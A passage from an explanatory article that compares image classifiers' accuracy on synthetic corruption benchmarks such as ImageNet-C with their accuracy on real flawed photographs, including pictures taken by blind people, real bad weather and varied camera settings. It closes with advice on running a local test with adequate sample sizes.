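| DeepAugment | 55% | 54.2% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 45% | 51.7% |
| Adversarial training | 74% | 71.6% |

Methods that helped with synthetic blur also helped with real blur, and adversarial training increased the error on both. The best method cut the error by 20 points on synthetic blur but only 7 on real blur. With 1,000 photographs, each error rate has a margin of error of about 3 points, so the order of the methods in the middle of the table is uncertain.

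These results are consistent with the weak correlation on ImageNetV2, because the two studies tested different kinds of change. Mintun and colleagues suggest that robustness to synthetic changes carries over to real ones when the two look alike, though they didn't test this on real corruptions.

### Pictures taken by blind people

A larger set of naturally flawed photographs comes from blind people who wanted to know what was in front of them. *A New Dataset Based on Images Taken by Blind People* (Akbarian Bafghi and Gurari, 2023) labelled 8,900 of these photographs using 200 ImageNet categories and tested 100 models on them. An answer counted as correct if it named any of the labelled objects. The table shows the five most accurate models.

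| Model | ImageNet | Photographs without flaws | Photographs with flaws |
|---|---|---|---|
| VOLO-D5 | 87.0% | 59.7% | 51.8% |
| ViT-L/16 | 87.1% | 56.2% | 46.8% |
| ConvNeXt-B | 85.8% | 56.0% | 46.9% |
| ViT-B/16 | 86.0% | 54.9% | 44.6% |
| ResNeXt-101, Instagram images | 84.2% | 54.8% | 48.1% |

Flaws lowered these models' accuracy by 7 to 10 points. Accuracy fell much more, by 27 to 31 points, from ImageNet to the unflawed photographs. At least three-quarters of the total loss therefore came from something other than the recorded flaws, such as different objects, backgrounds and viewpoints.

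Across all 100 models, the estimated gap between unflawed and flawed pictures was smallest for dark pictures (5.3 points) and blur (6.0). It was larger for poor framing (7.5), excessive brightness (11.1), rotation (14.6) and obstruction (17.5, though only 169 pictures were obstructed). ImageNet-C has no equivalent of rotation or obstruction, the two most harmful flaws.

The groups also overlap. Volunteers or paid workers checked 7,147 pictures for flaws, but the study's unflawed group has 3,949 pictures and its flawed group has 5,193, so at least 1,995 pictures must be in both. This is probably because two of five people were enough to assign either label. A cleaner division would probably show a larger effect of poor quality.

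Improvements on ImageNet-C carried over only partly to the flawed photographs. Across 90 models, a 10-point higher accuracy on ImageNet-C was associated with a 5.6-point higher accuracy on the flawed photographs, or 4.2 points for blur alone. Models with special robustness training did no better on the flawed photographs than expected from their ImageNet-C accuracy, while models trained on more data did 4.6 points better than expected.

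### Real snow, fog and darkness

*Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?* (Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues, 2025) compares synthetic corruptions at severity 3 with real bad weather on the road. The models label every pixel of a street scene instead of classifying the whole picture, so the results may not apply exactly to classifiers.

| Synthetic images | Real images | Correlation |
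|---|---|---|
| Average of 15 corruptions | All adverse conditions | 0.759 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.867 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.680 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.349 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.270 |

Synthetic snow predicted how classifiers ranked in real snow well, but synthetic fog was poor at predicting their ranking in real fog. The brightness result is less surprising, since ImageNet-C's brightness corruption makes pictures lighter.

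Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that the average is a reliable proxy, but this may be too strong because they correlated the models' scores without removing the effect of clean accuracy. A generally better model will tend to score higher on both tests, even if neither measures anything specific about robustness.

More realistic synthetic tests may help with fog. ImageNet-3DCC, which Wang and colleagues include in their survey, uses a scene's three-dimensional layout to add fog and blur.

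### Changing the camera and the light

Photographing the same pictures under different conditions limits changes in subject matter. To create the ImageNet-ES dataset, Baek, Park and colleagues (2024), in *Unexplored Faces of Robustness and Out-of-Distribution*, displayed 2,000 ImageNet pictures on a screen in a dark room and took 202,000 photographs of them. They varied the shutter speed, the aperture (the size of the lens opening) and the ISO setting (which controls sensitivity to light), and switched the room's lamps on and off.

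A screen produces its own light, so room lighting affects it less than it affects most objects. Baek, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Camera Sensor for Vision Models*, therefore built ImageNet-ES Diverse from 192,000 photographs of printed pictures (*Measurement Plasticity*, 2025) in six lighting conditions.

The table shows accuracy on 200 classes. "All settings" is the average over 27 manual settings. The last column gives accuracy with Lens, a method that photographs the scene with every setting and keeps the picture for which the model's confidence is highest.

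| Model | Original pictures | Screen, automatic exposure | Prints, automatic exposure | Prints, all settings | Prints, Lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 86.0% | 32.1% | 17.6% | 12.0% | 43.3% |
| ResNet-50, DeepAugment and AugMix | 87.0% | 53.2% | 36.2% | 23.6% | 65.1% |
| ResNet-152 | 87.8% | 41.1% | 21.9% | 14.2% | 48.8% |
| SwinV2-B | 91.9% | 60.0% | 30.8% | 18.5% | 55.3% |
| OpenCLIP, 632 million parameters | 94.9% | 79.0% | 45.5% | 29.3% | 74.4% |
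| DINOv2, 1.1 billion parameters | 94.7% | 84.3% | 62.8% | 35.3% | 82.9% |

The model that was most accurate on the original pictures lost just over half its accuracy on prints photographed with automatic exposure, which is designed for human viewers rather than classifiers. Choosing the camera setting for each scene raised ResNet-50's accuracy by 26 percentage points, almost as much as replacing ResNet-50 with OpenCLIP did.

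Lens suits still scenes better than moving ones, because trying all 27 settings takes 2.4 seconds. A faster version takes 0.16 seconds, but it reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy on prints from the full version's 34.6% to 25.1%, which is still above the 13.1% with automatic exposure. Lens also relies on confidence scores, which can be misleading on corrupted images.

DeepAugment and AugMix more than doubled ResNet-50's accuracy on prints with automatic exposure. The combination also performs well on ImageNet-C, so this result supports the benchmark. But Baek and colleagues list this network as pre-trained on ImageNet-21k, which may explain part of the gain.

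In the 2024 study, the same augmentations had a different effect during fine-tuning:

| ResNet-50 fine-tuning | ImageNet-C | ImageNet-ES |
|---|---|---|
| Cropping and flipping | 51.0% | 49.6% |
| Simple colour changes as well | 51.7% | 50.4% |
| DeepAugment and AugMix as well | 57.4% | 49.1% |
| Cropping and flipping, half of the images from the camera | 51.8% | 55.8% |
| All of these | 57.9% | 53.7% |

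Adding DeepAugment and AugMix raised accuracy on ImageNet-C by 5.7 points but lowered it on the camera images by 1.3. Baek and colleagues fine-tuned on only about 1,000 original pictures, so the drop is weak evidence that the augmentations harm performance on real cameras. Training on camera images has a clearer benefit, although the training and test photographs came from the same studio.

Test-time adaptation was also less dependable here than on ImageNet-C. With automatic exposure, replacing the batch statistics or using Tent lowered a ResNet-18's accuracy on the screen pictures from 39.2% to 30.7–34.2%. On prints, the same methods raised it from 13.1% to 15.8–20.0%. These methods work best when the images in a batch share a corruption, and automatic exposure can change the camera's settings from one shot to the next.

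A model may learn to recognise the camera. *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders* (2025) trained simple classifiers to predict ISO, aperture and shutter speed from the features of frozen networks. *Edge Reliability Gap in Vision-Language Models* (2026) cites it as evidence that traces of how an image was taken and processed can outweigh its content. If a factory photographs most faulty parts with one camera and most good parts with another, a classifier could learn to distinguish the cameras instead of detecting the faults.

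### Limits of real photographs as evidence

Real photographs are closer to actual use than ImageNet-C, but it is harder to tell why a model fails on them. The flawed pictures taken by blind people have about 1.6 recorded flaws each on average, so a low score on rotated pictures may be partly due to blur or bad framing. The CCC dataset, also in Wang and colleagues' survey, imitates such combinations by applying synthetic corruptions in pairs.

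The flaw labels record whether people noticed blur but not how strong it was, so the loss from blur may be smaller than the loss from rotation only because most of the blur was mild. The Flickr search has a similar problem because it finds pictures that someone chose to describe as blurry.

Subject matter can change along with image quality. Night photographs show different streets and fewer pedestrians as well as less light. In *The Many Faces of Robustness*, a ResNet-50's error on photographs of shopfronts rose only from 27.2% to 28.6% when the photographs came from older cameras, but it rose to 56.7% when they came from France. None of the augmentation methods tested helped much with the change of country.

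The camera studio controls settings and subject matter much better, but it photographs flat pictures, so it can't reproduce how light falls on a solid object or how a moving object blurs against a still background.

### From a benchmark score to a particular camera

A model with a large lead on ImageNet-C is worth including in a local trial, especially if the lead is on corruptions that resemble the expected ones, but the lead is a poor predictor of the model's accuracy there. Results on the pictures taken by blind people suggest that a 10-point lead on ImageNet-C shrinks to roughly 5 or 6 points on flawed photographs, though the relation could be quite different for another camera. A lead of 1 or 2 points may disappear entirely.

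The local test needs labelled photographs from the actual camera, with its usual lens, exposure and compression. They should cover the site's normal range of objects, weather and times of day. The test should also include clear photographs, because unfamiliar objects or backgrounds may reduce accuracy more than poor image quality does.

Where possible, the tester should photograph the same objects in good and bad conditions and record how severe each flaw is. Comparing these pairs separates the effect of image quality from the effect of subject matter. Reporting results separately for each condition also keeps many easy daytime photographs from hiding failures at night.

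The test set has to be large enough to measure accuracy as precisely as the decision requires. At 60% accuracy, the margin of error is about 10 points with 100 independent photographs and 3 points with 1,000. Neighbouring video frames are nearly identical, so 1,000 of them provide far less information than photographs of 1,000 separate scenes.

Comparing two models on the same photographs is more precise, because the difference depends only on the photographs that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Suppose that, out of 1,000 photographs, 90 are classified correctly by only the first model and 60 by only the second. The first model leads by 3 percentage points, with a margin of error of about 2.4 points.

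If the trial shows a specific weakness, such as motion blur at dusk, the operator can try a faster shutter or more light before changing the model. The operator can also fine-tune the model on photographs from the site, as long as the final test uses different days and scenes.
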